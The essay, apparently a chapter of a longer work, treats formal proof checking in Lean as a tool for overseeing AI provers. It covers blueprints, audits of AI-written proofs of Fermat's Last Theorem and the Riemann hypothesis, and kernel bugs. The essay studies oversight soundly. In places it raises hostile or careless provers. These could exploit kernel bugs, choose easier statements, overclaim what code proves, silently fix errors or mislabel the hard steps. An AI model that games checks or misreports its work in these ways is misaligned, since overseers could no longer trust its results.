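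Scholze turned to Lean because he doubted one of his own proofs. In December 2020 he asked Lean users to check a theorem from his work with Dustin Clausen on new algebraic foundations for parts of analysis. He thought it might be his most important theorem, and although several groups had studied it, he wasn't sure that anyone else had gone through every detail. In six months, volunteers led by Commelin checked the part that worried him. Commelin and Topaz led the whole project, the Liquid Tensor Experiment, to completion in July 2022. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Scholze wanted to convince himself that the proof was right, unlike Hales, who wanted to convince the world.

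Scholze said that he could not keep all the objects in the proof in mind at once, and suspected that readers had the same trouble. At each point, Lean shows the current goal and the facts available for proving it, which is the help Lamport wanted from structured proofs. Scholze also came to understand better why the argument worked. The team then had to persuade other people that its formal definitions were the intended ones, so it proved basic facts about the defined objects as examples. Topaz has since said that only human mathematicians can judge whether such definitions are right.

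### Famous cases as evidence

These cases are well known because something dramatic happened in them, so they can't show how often ordinary refereeing fails. We know about Kempe's error only because Heawood found it. Formal projects that stall are also less likely to become famous. All three completed projects confirmed theorems that their authors believed, so they give little evidence of how often a formal check would overturn an accepted result. Hales and Scholze had themselves asked for the checks and wanted to know if something was wrong.

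A single case can still disprove a general claim. This dispute has lasted since 2018 even though the parties agree on which step is in question, so agreeing on the step doesn't always end a dispute. The successes can likewise show that a way of dividing up work is possible, even if they can't show how often it succeeds.

### Blueprints and the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa theorem

The clearest example of people contributing to a proof without mastering it came in 2023. That November, Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao announced a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. They proved the version for strings of n bits, added without carrying. If a set A of these strings is a subgroup, meaning that the sum of any two members is also a member, then the set of all such sums is no larger than A. The theorem says that if the set of sums is not much larger than A, then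 A is close to a subgroup. Specifically, if the set of sums is at most K times as large as A, then 2K^12 shifted copies of some subgroup no larger than A are enough to cover A. For K = 2 this is 8,192 copies, however long the strings are.

Tao, Yaël Dillies and Bhavik Mehta organised a Lean formalisation within days, using a kind of *blueprint* that Patrick Massot had developed for earlier Lean projects. A blueprint is a human-readable version of the proof, divided into small definitions and lemmas, each linked to its Lean counterpart. A program draws these as a graph with an arrow from each result to those that depend on it. Colours show which statements and proofs are already in Lean and which are ready for someone to work on.

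In a tour of the project, Tao used a lemma about a quantity d, which measures a kind of distance between two random variables X and Y. The lemma says that d is never negative. An earlier lemma in the graph says that

|H(X) − H(Y)| ≤ 2d,

where H is a measure of randomness called entropy. An absolute value can't be negative, so 2d can't be either, and neither can d. Whoever proves this in Lean doesn't need to know what d is for, or even what entropy is. The earlier lemma doesn't need a proof yet, because Lean allows a placeholder in its place and keeps track of which results depend on one.

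About two dozen people took part and finished in roughly three weeks. This is factored cognition with an exact rule for combining the parts. Each contributor works on one node, the kernel checks the proof, and the main theorem is proved once no placeholders remain. A careless or dishonest contributor can waste time but can't make a correct kernel accept a false lemma. If someone states a lemma wrongly, the mistake usually shows up when nobody can prove it, or when it doesn't provide what the next proof requires. Mistakes in the definitions or the final statement are the main exception, so the organisers have to read those carefully. When Jyun-Jie Liao found a way to reduce the exponent from 12 to 11, contributors could keep most of the formal proof and repair the parts affected.

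Ought's relay teams also passed small pieces of work between people who couldn't see the whole, and solved four puzzles out of forty. Their members had to discover the solution as they went, relying on notes that the next person might misread. The contributors to the Freiman–Ruzsa project started with a finished proof that people who understood all of it had already divided into lemmas. Each lemma had an exact statement, so nobody had to guess what the others needed. Project LANA had capable people and the same software, but its members didn't know at first where the problem lay. After a year of intensive meetings, they could state the missing node but still couldn't prove it.

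Other projects have worked the same way. Alex Kontorovich designed a blueprint for the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers. According to the Simons Foundation, software engineers with a few free hours on a weekend proved individual goals from it. Participants in a 2025 workshop spent five days on the remaining goals, and Kontorovich then completed the last step. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, compares the mathematician in such a project to a program manager who designs the structure while people around the world fill in the gaps.

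Tao was assigning lemmas to volunteers in much the same way in January 2026. *Explicit estimates, outstanding tasks v2* (Tao, 2026) lists the remaining pieces of a proof about "highly abundant" numbers, whose divisors add up to more than those of any smaller number. The proof was meant to show that the smallest number divisible by everything from 1 to n is not highly abundant when n is large. One way is to find a smaller number M whose divisors add up to at least as much, and one of the lemmas gave a lower bound on the sum of M's divisors, divided by M. Its proof uses the fact that divisor sums multiply when two numbers share no factor. For example, the divisor sums of 4 and 3 are 7 and 4, so the divisor sum of 12 is 28. The volunteers had nearly finished after little more than a day. Their proof also relied on an estimate of how often primes occur in short intervals, which had been stated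 in Lean but not proved. Nobody had written a blueprint for that proof, so the theorem would remain conditional until somebody proved the estimate.

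## Audits of the machine-checked AI proofs of 2026

In 2026, AI systems began writing formal proofs far faster than people can. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In August 2026, Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is 3 or more.

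Claude's agents divided the work much as the Freiman–Ruzsa volunteers had. They used Prove2Me, a platform that keeps all the statements in one tree and tracks which proofs depend on which. DAPLab, the Columbia University group behind it, reports in *Prove2Me* (2026) that earlier attempts without the platform failed because agents lost track of dependencies and repeated one another's work. The version that Anthropic describes in its technical report has 29,511 theorems, whose proofs contain about 533,000 smaller lemmas.

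Andrew Wiles had proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, so nobody doubted it. The Riemann hypothesis and the open problems that OpenAI's models worked on are a harder test of machine checking, because no reader could vouch for what the prover found. Readers had to decide how much to trust the small program that checked it.

### How a kernel checks a proof

Lean is based on *type theory*, in which everything has a type. The number 6 has the type "natural number". A statement is also a type, and anything that has that type is a proof of the statement. A proof that 6 is even therefore has the type "6 is even".

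A lemma works like a function. For example, the lemma that the square of an even number is even takes a number n and a proof that n is even, and returns a proof that n² is even. When a prover applies this lemma to 6, the kernel substitutes 6 for n, works out that the second input must have the type "6 is even", and compares this with the type of the proof supplied. If they match, the result has the type "6² is even" and can be used in the next step. If the prover supplied a proof that 8 is even, the kernel rejects it. A long proof nests many such steps inside one another, and the type of the finished proof has to match the theorem. The kernel also has to calculate, because it treats expressions such as 2 + 2 and 4 as the same.

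Hardly anyone writes a long proof in this form. People and models write shorter instructions, which other parts of Lean expand into it. Bugs in those parts don't put the theorem at risk as long as the kernel checks what they produce.

Lean also has three standard axioms. Roughly, these are that equivalent statements are equal, that one can choose a member of any nonempty collection, and that one can form a new collection by treating related objects as equal. A command lists the axioms that a theorem depends on. The list shows if a prover has skipped part of the proof or added an axiom of its own.

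### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a separate project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, examined Claude's version. He told Anthropic that it proves the theorem with no assumptions beyond the axioms of mathematics. In November he wrote the Xena post, which explains how to interpret the claim that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it. He gives readers four questions to ask:

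1. Does the formal statement match the informal claim?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

Buzzard's two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is false because it allows 0, fails on the first question. Allowing 0 makes the statement too strong, and the prover's failure to prove it would eventually reveal the mistake. Making a statement too weak is more dangerous. If the author had accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no n would qualify, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of a statement that covers no cases.

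Compiling means that Lean turns the source code into finished proofs without errors. Buzzard compiled the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, because compiling Lean code can run other commands, and AI-written code could in theory delete his files. The main theorem also has to be in a file that the build includes. Otherwise everything can compile without Lean checking the theorem.

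A project can contain the right statement and still not prove it. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out that anyone can write 2 + 2 = 5 as a named statement in Lean without proving it. Someone could also call an easier statement TheRiemannHypothesis, or redefine the natural numbers so that a different theorem looks like Fermat's. The tool Comparator guards against this. A person puts the intended statement in a short file that relies only on trusted definitions, with a placeholder for the proof. Comparator then checks that the theorem in the prover's code has the same statement.

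The last question arises because a program that runs during compilation might interfere with the kernel. The safest method is to export the finished proof to a plain data file, which can't run code, and have several kernels check it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which need protection only against mistakes, from malicious ones, which may be designed to trick the user. It treats all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, which is a worst-case assumption rather than a claim about AI systems' intent.

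### The audit of the Riemann hypothesis proof

People worked through all four questions within about a day of Alpöge's release on 20 November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran many of the checks using Claude Code and posted the results as they came in.

The statement was the easiest part, because it was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. In Mathlib's version, the real part of s is 1/2 for every complex number s that meets three conditions:

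- The zeta function is 0 at s.
- s is not equal to −2(n + 1) for any natural number n.
- s is not 1.

The second condition leaves out −2, −4, −6 and so on, where the function is known to be 0. The third leaves out the one point where the function has no value in ordinary mathematics, although Mathlib has to assign one there.

A small mistake here could have made the whole proof worthless. If n could be any complex number, every s would equal −2(n + 1) for some n. No s would then meet the second condition, so the formal statement would be true even if the Riemann hypothesis were false. Lean could accept a proof of seventeen million lines without revealing the mistake.

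To confirm that Alpöge's code proves Mathlib's statement, volunteers wrote a file that states the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. The Lean and Mathlib communities report that two independent tools, Comparator and a feature of the con-leche kernel, found that the statement in this file exactly matches the one the code proves. Sutherland also compared the 8,322 Mathlib files used in the build with the official copies, byte for byte, and confirmed that nobody had changed a definition. The theorem depends only on the three standard axioms.

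This comparison rules out a common failure, in which a project proves a theorem only with an extra assumption. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a guide to the proof, separately checks the part of the argument showing that the hypothesis follows *if* a certain estimate about prime numbers holds. Two kernels accept this part, but it doesn't prove the hypothesis on its own. The complete proof also establishes the estimate.

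Sutherland recorded when each check finished on 20 November, in Coordinated Universal Time:

| Check | Finished | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules (files) | 16:43 | No errors |
| Recheck every module with Lean's kernel | About 18:17 | All accepted |
| nanoda, on the exported proof | 19:05 | Accepted after 27 min 42 s |
| con-leche, on the exported proof | 21:19 | Accepted after 3 min 15 s |
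| con-leche, comparing statements | 21:19 | All five main theorems match |
| lean4lean, module by module | About 21:55 | All accepted |

Five modules at first exceeded lean4lean's step limit, but passed when Sutherland raised it. An older version of con-leche gave no verdict because it doesn't support a kind of definition that the proof uses, which is a failure of completeness rather than soundness.

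Lean's own kernel was still checking the exported file when Sutherland updated his page at 22:05. By the following afternoon, the kernel and several other checkers had also accepted it. Dozens of people had compiled the code themselves and got the same exported proof. The two communities then certified both the statement and the proof.

The proof is correct. For it to be wrong, several kernels, written by different programmers in different languages, would all have to accept the same false argument. Claude helped find the proof, and it also ran Sutherland's checks and wrote con-leche, which is more involvement in the audit than one might like. But running a kernel doesn't require judgement, many other people ran them too, and another programmer, Chris Bailey, wrote nanoda. The audit is a clear success for step-by-step checking, because people who could neither produce nor follow the proof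 had excellent reasons to accept it a day later.

### OpenAI's October release

When OpenAI published 722 papers about 372 open problems on 6 October, readers had much less information for judging them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* offers Lean versions of many of the proofs and promises more as they become available. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, and that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

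A month later, Buzzard reported that 290 of the results came with Lean code, but in around 38 cases (13%) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that it published before some of the formalisations were complete. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, in full generality. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls that corollary impressive, but a reader told only that the paper "comes with Lean code" would think Lean had checked much more.

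None of the three retracted papers, which shared a sign error, had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that Lean prevents such errors. A little under half of the papers had some Lean code, so even if the code made no difference, there would be about a one in five or six chance that none of the three retracted papers had any. Buzzard stresses that he has no reason to expect the unchecked projects to fail his tests. For many of them, people hadn't done the tests.

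The same gap appeared in December, when OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is equivalent to the standard sphere for the purposes of calculus. The Lean code proves that at least one exception exists, which is enough to disprove it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) notes that the six accompanying papers make broader claims, including that there are infinitely many exceptions. A reader can rely on Lean for the disproof but not for all of the broader claims.

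Small projects make this kind of mistake too. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies Buzzard's questions to the website's own pages and the 26 Lean files behind them. It reports that six kernels accepted every file, but that thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved and two files no longer compiled in the newest version of Lean. The site has corrected all of these errors. The overclaiming was the bigger problem, and checking the files with more kernels would not have found it.

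### A correct theorem beside an unchecked paper

Even when the main theorems match, Lean may have checked a different argument from the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, give a school-level example. They asked GPT-6 Astra to put into Lean a proof that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

The written proof wrongly factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the polynomial is 1, but this factorisation gives −1. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), in its Lean proof. Lean accepted that proof, which was valid, but the written proof was still wrong. Barkallah and colleagues worried that a model could silently correct errors in the same way when it rewrites a proof in ordinary language.

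Bastounis and colleagues then turned to a much harder case. In September, OpenAI had announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time, and had released Lean code with it. One lemma in OpenAI's paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest result in the Lean code is weaker because it needs m + 5, and its proof sums a different series. Another estimate differs so much between the paper and the code that the two versions are hard to compare, and the code uses a different argument to prove it.

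These differences don't threaten the main theorem, because the Lean proof is complete without the paper's stronger estimates. But a mathematician who cites the paper's bound with m + 4 derivatives is relying on a claim that this Lean theorem doesn't support. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the paper needs the same peer review as any other, though they don't claim that it contains an error.

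They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee faithful translation from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. They describe the task as harder than the halting problem, which is to decide for every possible program whether it will eventually stop. Success is still possible in particular cases, just as we can often tell that a given program will stop. GPT-6 Astra found the discrepancy between m + 4 and m + 5 in under four minutes once they had told it which lemma worried them.

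An overseer who needs to know only whether the theorem is true can ignore the paper. But if she needs to know why it is true, or wants to reuse a step, the kernel's check of a different argument doesn't help her.

### When the kernel was wrong

All of this assumes that the kernel works. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted a false proof because of a bug. The proof was a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture that Ramana Kumar had used AI to help produce. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1.

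De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel bug was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. His team published a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. Nanoda had also accepted the false proof, because of an unrelated bug. Its developer had already fixed that bug, but the check had used a version a week out of date. Lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its programmers had carried that part over from the official version.

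This case shows two limits on repeated checking. Lean4lean missed the same error as the official kernel because the two shared a design. Nanoda's bug was separate, but a prover that can look for both bugs can write a proof that both nanoda and the official kernel accept. Kumar thinks the overlap in timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen the report on nanoda's bug.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, was unimpressed by the use of independent checkers as a backup. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), he compares it to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first one breaks down, that the spare doesn't start either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an unsound proof that a proof assistant's own kernel had accepted. He thinks Lean's kernel does too much, and prefers an older design, used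 in Isabelle, in which the programming language ensures that only a few basic rules can create theorems.

The bug hunt that followed partly answers him. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the Lean developers search the kernel with an AI system specialised in security, and they found several more programming mistakes. Nanoda caught all of them, so a second kernel would have protected against them. But these were bugs that people went looking for, and they don't show how often a second kernel would stop a prover searching for a way past it.

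Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. This is reassuring about the proofs of 2026, but it is one developer's experience, and a successful attempt would be harder to notice than a failed one.

### Kernels with proofs of their own

Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, decided that the best remedy was a checker proven never to accept a false theorem. He first tried something more modest and had Claude write a checker that justified each of its steps in a simpler logical system based on set theory. This would have made each accepted proof trustworthy without proving the checker correct in general. The checker could handle a large part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow.

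Its successor, con-leche, doesn't need to justify its steps each time, because it comes with a general proof. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, there is an interpretation of them in set theory that makes every theorem true. No interpretation makes a contradiction true, so con-leche can't accept a proof of one unless set theory is inconsistent. Claude wrote both the program and its proof under Breitner's supervision. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in only about 100 seconds using eight processor threads.

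A bug in the software that compiles the program or supports it as it runs could still make it go wrong. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. De Moura (2026) says in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that a bug of this kind is very unlikely to affect both languages in the same way. Since October, one command has let users recheck a Lean project with the kernels con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean, and with a hardened version of the official kernel.

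Lean's official kernel, which had the bugs, also checked the proof that con-leche is sound, so trusting that proof means trusting the kernel. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) lists this kind of regress as one of three basic failings of automated proof, along with specification and usefulness. The regress is real, since people have to trust something in the end, but the problem gets smaller at each stage. An old bug would matter here only if con-leche's soundness proof depended on it and con-leche then had a fault that made it accept the same false theorem as the other kernels. For the Riemann proof, that is a much smaller worry than the errors that ordinary refereeing misses.

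### Checking what a theorem says

DeMillo and Lipton's objection about specification is harder to answer. A verified kernel guarantees that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that they are the definitions its readers have in mind. How much a person has to read to find out varies enormously:

| Statement | Main definitions | Lines to check beyond Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | In Mathlib | None |
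| Classification of finite simple groups | In Tau Ceti, an AI-written library | About 5,600 |
| Hodge conjecture | In a proposed addition to a collection of conjectures | Over 10,000 |

The AI company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification says that each finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. Most of the sporadic groups aren't yet in Mathlib, so the statement takes their definitions from the Tau Ceti library. According to Tau Ceti, AI systems write and review the library's code, while people control the roadmaps that direct the work. By November, Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the library's definitions of the sporadic groups.

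Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the formal statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof does guard against some mistakes. If the definition of the Monster described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list. The theorem that every finite simple group is on the list would then be false, and a sound kernel would accept no proof of it. But the proof doesn't guard against definitions that are too broad. If one of the families accidentally included every simple group, the theorem would be easier to prove. The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture has even less support, because nobody has used its 10,000 lines of definitions in a proof of the conjecture.

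A reader can test a statement by changing it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* does this for Alpöge's release, which also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function. Three of the statements about these functions are the release's own and hadn't been through Mathlib's review. Two of the three apply only to points with real part strictly greater than 0. They would be false if they also included points with real part 0, because some Dirichlet L-functions have zeros there. Removing conditions one at a time shows what each is for, but the reader has to know which zeros to expect.

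The theorem statement should also be set by a person before the prover starts. A system that chooses both the statement and the proof can drift towards an easier theorem, even without trying to mislead, because it will succeed in proving the statements that are too weak. Comparator's short file prevents this if a person writes it or reads it closely.

DeMillo, Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing its proof. Mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof in a day, before any of that could happen, which counts against this view. But they could do so partly because specialists had already read, criticised and reused Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis. Specialists haven't done this for the definitions of the sporadic groups in Tau Ceti. Reading those and the other definitions that the classification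 relies on would take about 93 hours at a minute per line, and the reader would have to know the groups well enough to recognise a wrong definition.

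## What finer steps cost

Finer steps give the prover more to write and the overseer more to store and check. Machines can now do most of the writing and checking, but an overseer who wants to know why the conclusion holds still has to understand the steps herself.

### How much longer a proof becomes

Numbering the steps of an ordinary proof adds relatively little length. Lamport's structured version of one short proof took up 40% more space than the prose version. Proof assistants require much more detail. The usual measure of this growth is the *de Bruijn factor*, the size of a formal text divided by the size of the informal text it translates. It is named after N. G. de Bruijn, who created Automath, an early computer proof checker. He noticed that texts grew by a factor of perhaps 10 or 20 in translation, but that the factor stayed the same further into a book. If that holds generally,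 an argument twice as long takes only twice as much writing to formalise.

Wiedijk, in *The De Bruijn Factor*, compresses both texts before comparing them, so that long names and blank space hardly count. His first example, Edmund Landau's book on the foundations of arithmetic, grew from 42 to 155 kilobytes. He added more examples in *The "de Bruijn factor"*, and the Zulip Chat Archive (2020), a record of Lean users' discussions, has one for Lean:

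| Text | Proof assistant | De Bruijn factor |
|---|---|---|
| Landau's book | Automath | 3.7 |
| Section of a computer science paper | Mizar | 3.1 |
| Four pages on continuous lattices | Mizar | 4.1 |
| Three pages of analysis | HOL | 3.7 |
| One page of topology | HOL | 3.7 |
| Four pages of algebra | HOL | 4.1 |
| One page of logic | HOL | 1.3 |
| One page of topological analysis | HOL | 8.8 |
| One page of number theory | HOL | 0.44 |
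| Proof of the sensitivity theorem | Lean | 5.1 |

Most of these are close to four, but Wiedijk suspects this is because people choose texts whose difficulty suits their system. The factor also depends on how much the original leaves out. The computer science paper lists some facts without proof, calling them easy to derive, but a formal version has to prove them. The page of number theory got shorter, presumably because HOL's automatic procedures handled steps that the author had spelled out.

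In 2018, the logician Neil Tennant gave a far higher estimate, an increase of two or three orders of magnitude, in a message quoted in FOM's *blow-up factor*, from a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. Estimates can differ this much if they count different texts. The full proof that Lean's kernel checks, which only machines have to read, is far longer than the code that people or models write. For the Riemann hypothesis, the full proof is 61.6 gigabytes, according to Sutherland, or about 3,500 characters for every line of code.

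### Seventeen million lines, then 76,000

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) notes that Wiles's proof of the theorem is 129 pages long. Claude's formal version has about 13 million lines, or 10.5 million by Anthropic's count if automatically generated boilerplate is excluded. The full version has roughly 100,000 lines for each page of Wiles's proof, but the comparison is unfair because Wiles relied on a large earlier literature that Claude also had to formalise. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard puts this literature at thousands of pages. If it was 5,000, each page became about 2,700 lines of Lean on average.

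Much of that length was unnecessary. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run in which 1,000 agents proved the theorem again in a seventh of the length. The agents started with a list of 59 milestones and 47 lemmas proved in the first run, so some of the reduction came from earlier work.

The Riemann proof shrank far more. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, counts 17,374,215 lines in Alpöge's release. Volunteers first tried deleting everything that the final theorem didn't use. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a Chinese news article, that this could remove only about 8% of the code and that the trimmed version never compiled. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a complete rewrite with about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein's computer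 checks confirmed that the rewrite is correct.

The theorem depended on nearly all of the original code, yet a different proof could do without more than 99% of it. This can happen if, for example, a prover writes a separate lemma for each of a hundred similar cases. The proof uses every lemma, so none can be deleted, but a rewrite can replace them all with one general lemma. A proof's length therefore depends on how the prover approached it, and a huge first version doesn't show that the theorem needs a huge proof. The 76,000 lines are also only an upper limit. To find the minimum, someone would have to rule out every shorter text, which is far beyond any computer.

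Comparisons of proof size are fair only when both versions prove the same thing. *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025), a blog post about proving software correct, calls such comparisons meaningless if they ignore how complete the specification is. For example, a sorting program that always returns an empty list is easy to prove correct if the specification requires only that the output be in order. The proof gets longer once the specification also requires the output to contain everything in the input.

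Sernau's group also wrote a version for human readers, with clearer structure and a guide. It has about 300,000 lines of code, four times as many as the compact version. An overseer who plans to read a proof shouldn't ask for the shortest one, because a prover can save lines by packing more into each step.

### People, money and machines

Skilled labour used to be the main cost of a formal proof:

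| Project | Time | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | About 20 work-years | Hales and collaborators |
| Odd order theorem | 6 years | Gonthier's team |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment | 19 months | Volunteers |
| Fermat, Buzzard's version | 5 years of funding | Buzzard and collaborators |
| Fermat, August 2026 | 11 days | A researcher and dozens of AI agents |
| Fermat, November 2026 | 28.7 hours | 1,000 AI agents |

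The Kepler figure is total labour, and the others are elapsed time. If all 1,000 agents worked throughout the November run, they worked 28,700 hours in total, about as many as a person works in sixteen years. Much of the speed therefore came from running agents in parallel, which is possible only because a formal proof divides cleanly into parts. Running that many agents also takes a lot of hardware. When Martin's team ran 100 agents on one shared machine, the team had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

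The August run used about six billion output tokens, the small units of text that a model writes. As an illustration, The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* puts their cost at $300,000, using the list price of a comparable model. The estimate excludes the text the agents read, the computers that compiled their code and the researcher's time. Buzzard, who received £1 million for his five-year project, wonders whether Anthropic spent more. He had promised a less complete proof than Claude delivered, one that started from what mathematicians knew in the 1980s, but he had also promised additions to Lean's library and a document to help people explore the modern proof, which Claude did not deliver.

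Failed attempts cost money too, and people seldom publish them. One exception is *claude vs student rocq proof*, which describes a four-day attempt to get Claude to complete a proof in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. The attempt cost about $3,000 and took more than 3,000 rounds of compiling. Claude kept producing scripts that nearly worked, but it never finished the proof. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on a public lecture, Tao (2026) complains more generally that AI companies announce successes but often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much computing they used.

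Formalising ordinary research papers now takes much less labour. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says he took about ten hours of Lean classes and was probably the worst student. A few months later, he and a colleague used AI to formalise two of their papers within a month. That training was enough for him to check confidently that the formal versions were correct, which is the part an overseer would have to do. Wiedijk predicted that people would adopt proof assistants for serious work once the de Bruijn factor fell below some threshold. Taylor's colleagues adopted Lean even though the factor hadn't fallen, because they no longer had to write the code themselves. One of them, who had never used Lean before March 2026, has since produced several million lines.

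The overseer also needs a computer. Compiling the original Riemann proof took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine, according to Jay. The rewrite takes one or two hours on a machine with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, if Lean's library is already compiled. But she doesn't have to compile anything. Sutherland provides the full proof as a 7.7-gigabyte download, and she can check it on one machine:

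| Kernel | Time | Processor threads | Total thread time |
|---|---|---|---|
| con-leche | 3 min 15 s | 64 | 3.5 hours |
| nanoda | 27 min 42 s | 80 | 37 hours |

The overseer needn't trust whoever compiled the file, because the kernel checks everything in it. The prover therefore does nearly all the extra work of writing in tiny steps. In ordinary language, the prover may also become less accurate, as happened in prover-verifier games, where this loss is called the legibility tax. The overseer also has no kernel to check the steps for her.

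Length can still be a problem if the prover is hostile. Mathematics and Computation (2016), a blog on logic and computing, argues that mathematicians deal easily with overlong proofs because they cooperate. They give up on a proof once they have used the time they set aside for checking it. The blog contrasts this with proof-carrying code, where a program comes with a proof that it is safe to run, and the supplier may be an adversary. An overseer can give up too, but if she has a deadline, rejecting a correct proof may do harm. She can protect herself by setting a size limit in advance, so that the prover has to shorten the proof.

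### Certified but unexplained

A machine can certify a proof before anyone knows why the theorem is true. A few days after the release of the Riemann proof, Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that such a text isn't a proof in the sense that matters, because a proof has to be intelligible and shareable to justify what mathematicians believe. Mathematicians take many results from other fields on trust, but someone with a proof can in principle check it alone. Formal proofs became the ideal because ordinary proofs, which leave gaps, can supposedly be expanded into formal ones. De Toffoli and Duede suggest that the flood of AI-written formal proofs may lead mathematicians to choose a different ideal.

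Their point about ideas is stronger than their point about trust. Anyone with a large enough computer can run a kernel on the Riemann proof, and a sceptic can write her own kernel. She still relies on hardware and software, but she doesn't have to take Alpöge's or Claude's word. Making readability part of the definition of a proof is also awkward. At a minute per line, the original would take a reader about 165 working years and the compact version nearly nine months. If the original is too long to be a proof and the compact version isn't, the Riemann hypothesis was proved five days after mathematicians had excellent reasons to believe it. The word can be used that way, but the compact version didn't change whether an overseer could rely on the theorem.

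Tao cares more about what mathematicians want from solving problems than about the definition. He lists five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. If AI speeds up the first two, unexplained proofs will accumulate, waiting for the other three. He therefore wants the profession to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for digesting proofs, by which he means explaining, refereeing, publishing and reworking them. His rule of thumb is that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He says a proof that nobody can explain should be "viewed as incomplete, even if it has been formally verified". By this standard, Alpöge's release was incomplete, since he hadn't mastered large parts of the argument.

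Tao also warns that a proof can be too smooth. The parts that human writers found hard tend to show, for instance in an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. Tao learned how the mathematician Jean Bourgain thought partly by struggling through his difficult papers. AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial points and pass quickly over the interesting ones. Splitting a proof into small steps could make this worse, because a routine calculation and the central idea may each become a dozen steps that look alike. One of Lamport's referees had made a similar complaint. A prover could help by marking the steps it found hardest, though a dishonest one would mark the wrong ones.

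Experience with AI-written code supports Tao's concern. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argue that a formal proof has little value if nobody uses it. In February, Math, Inc. used AI to formalise a sphere-packing result that a group of mathematicians was already working on. The group tried to clean up the AI's code, found this more trouble than it was worth, and went back to writing its own, still with AI's help. Avigad and colleagues expect Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to have little lasting value for the same reason. Nobody doubted either theorem, so a proof would have added much only if people could learn from it or build on it.

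The reply is that a checker only needs to know whether a result is correct. *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (2025) argues that a machine-checked proof saves readers from worrying that the theorem is false. It quotes de Bruijn, who wrote in 1991 that referees could then "concentrate on whether the paper is interesting and new". Avigad and colleagues partly agree. They write that when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, the Lean proof left little doubt that the result was correct, even though the written proof was mostly incomprehensible.

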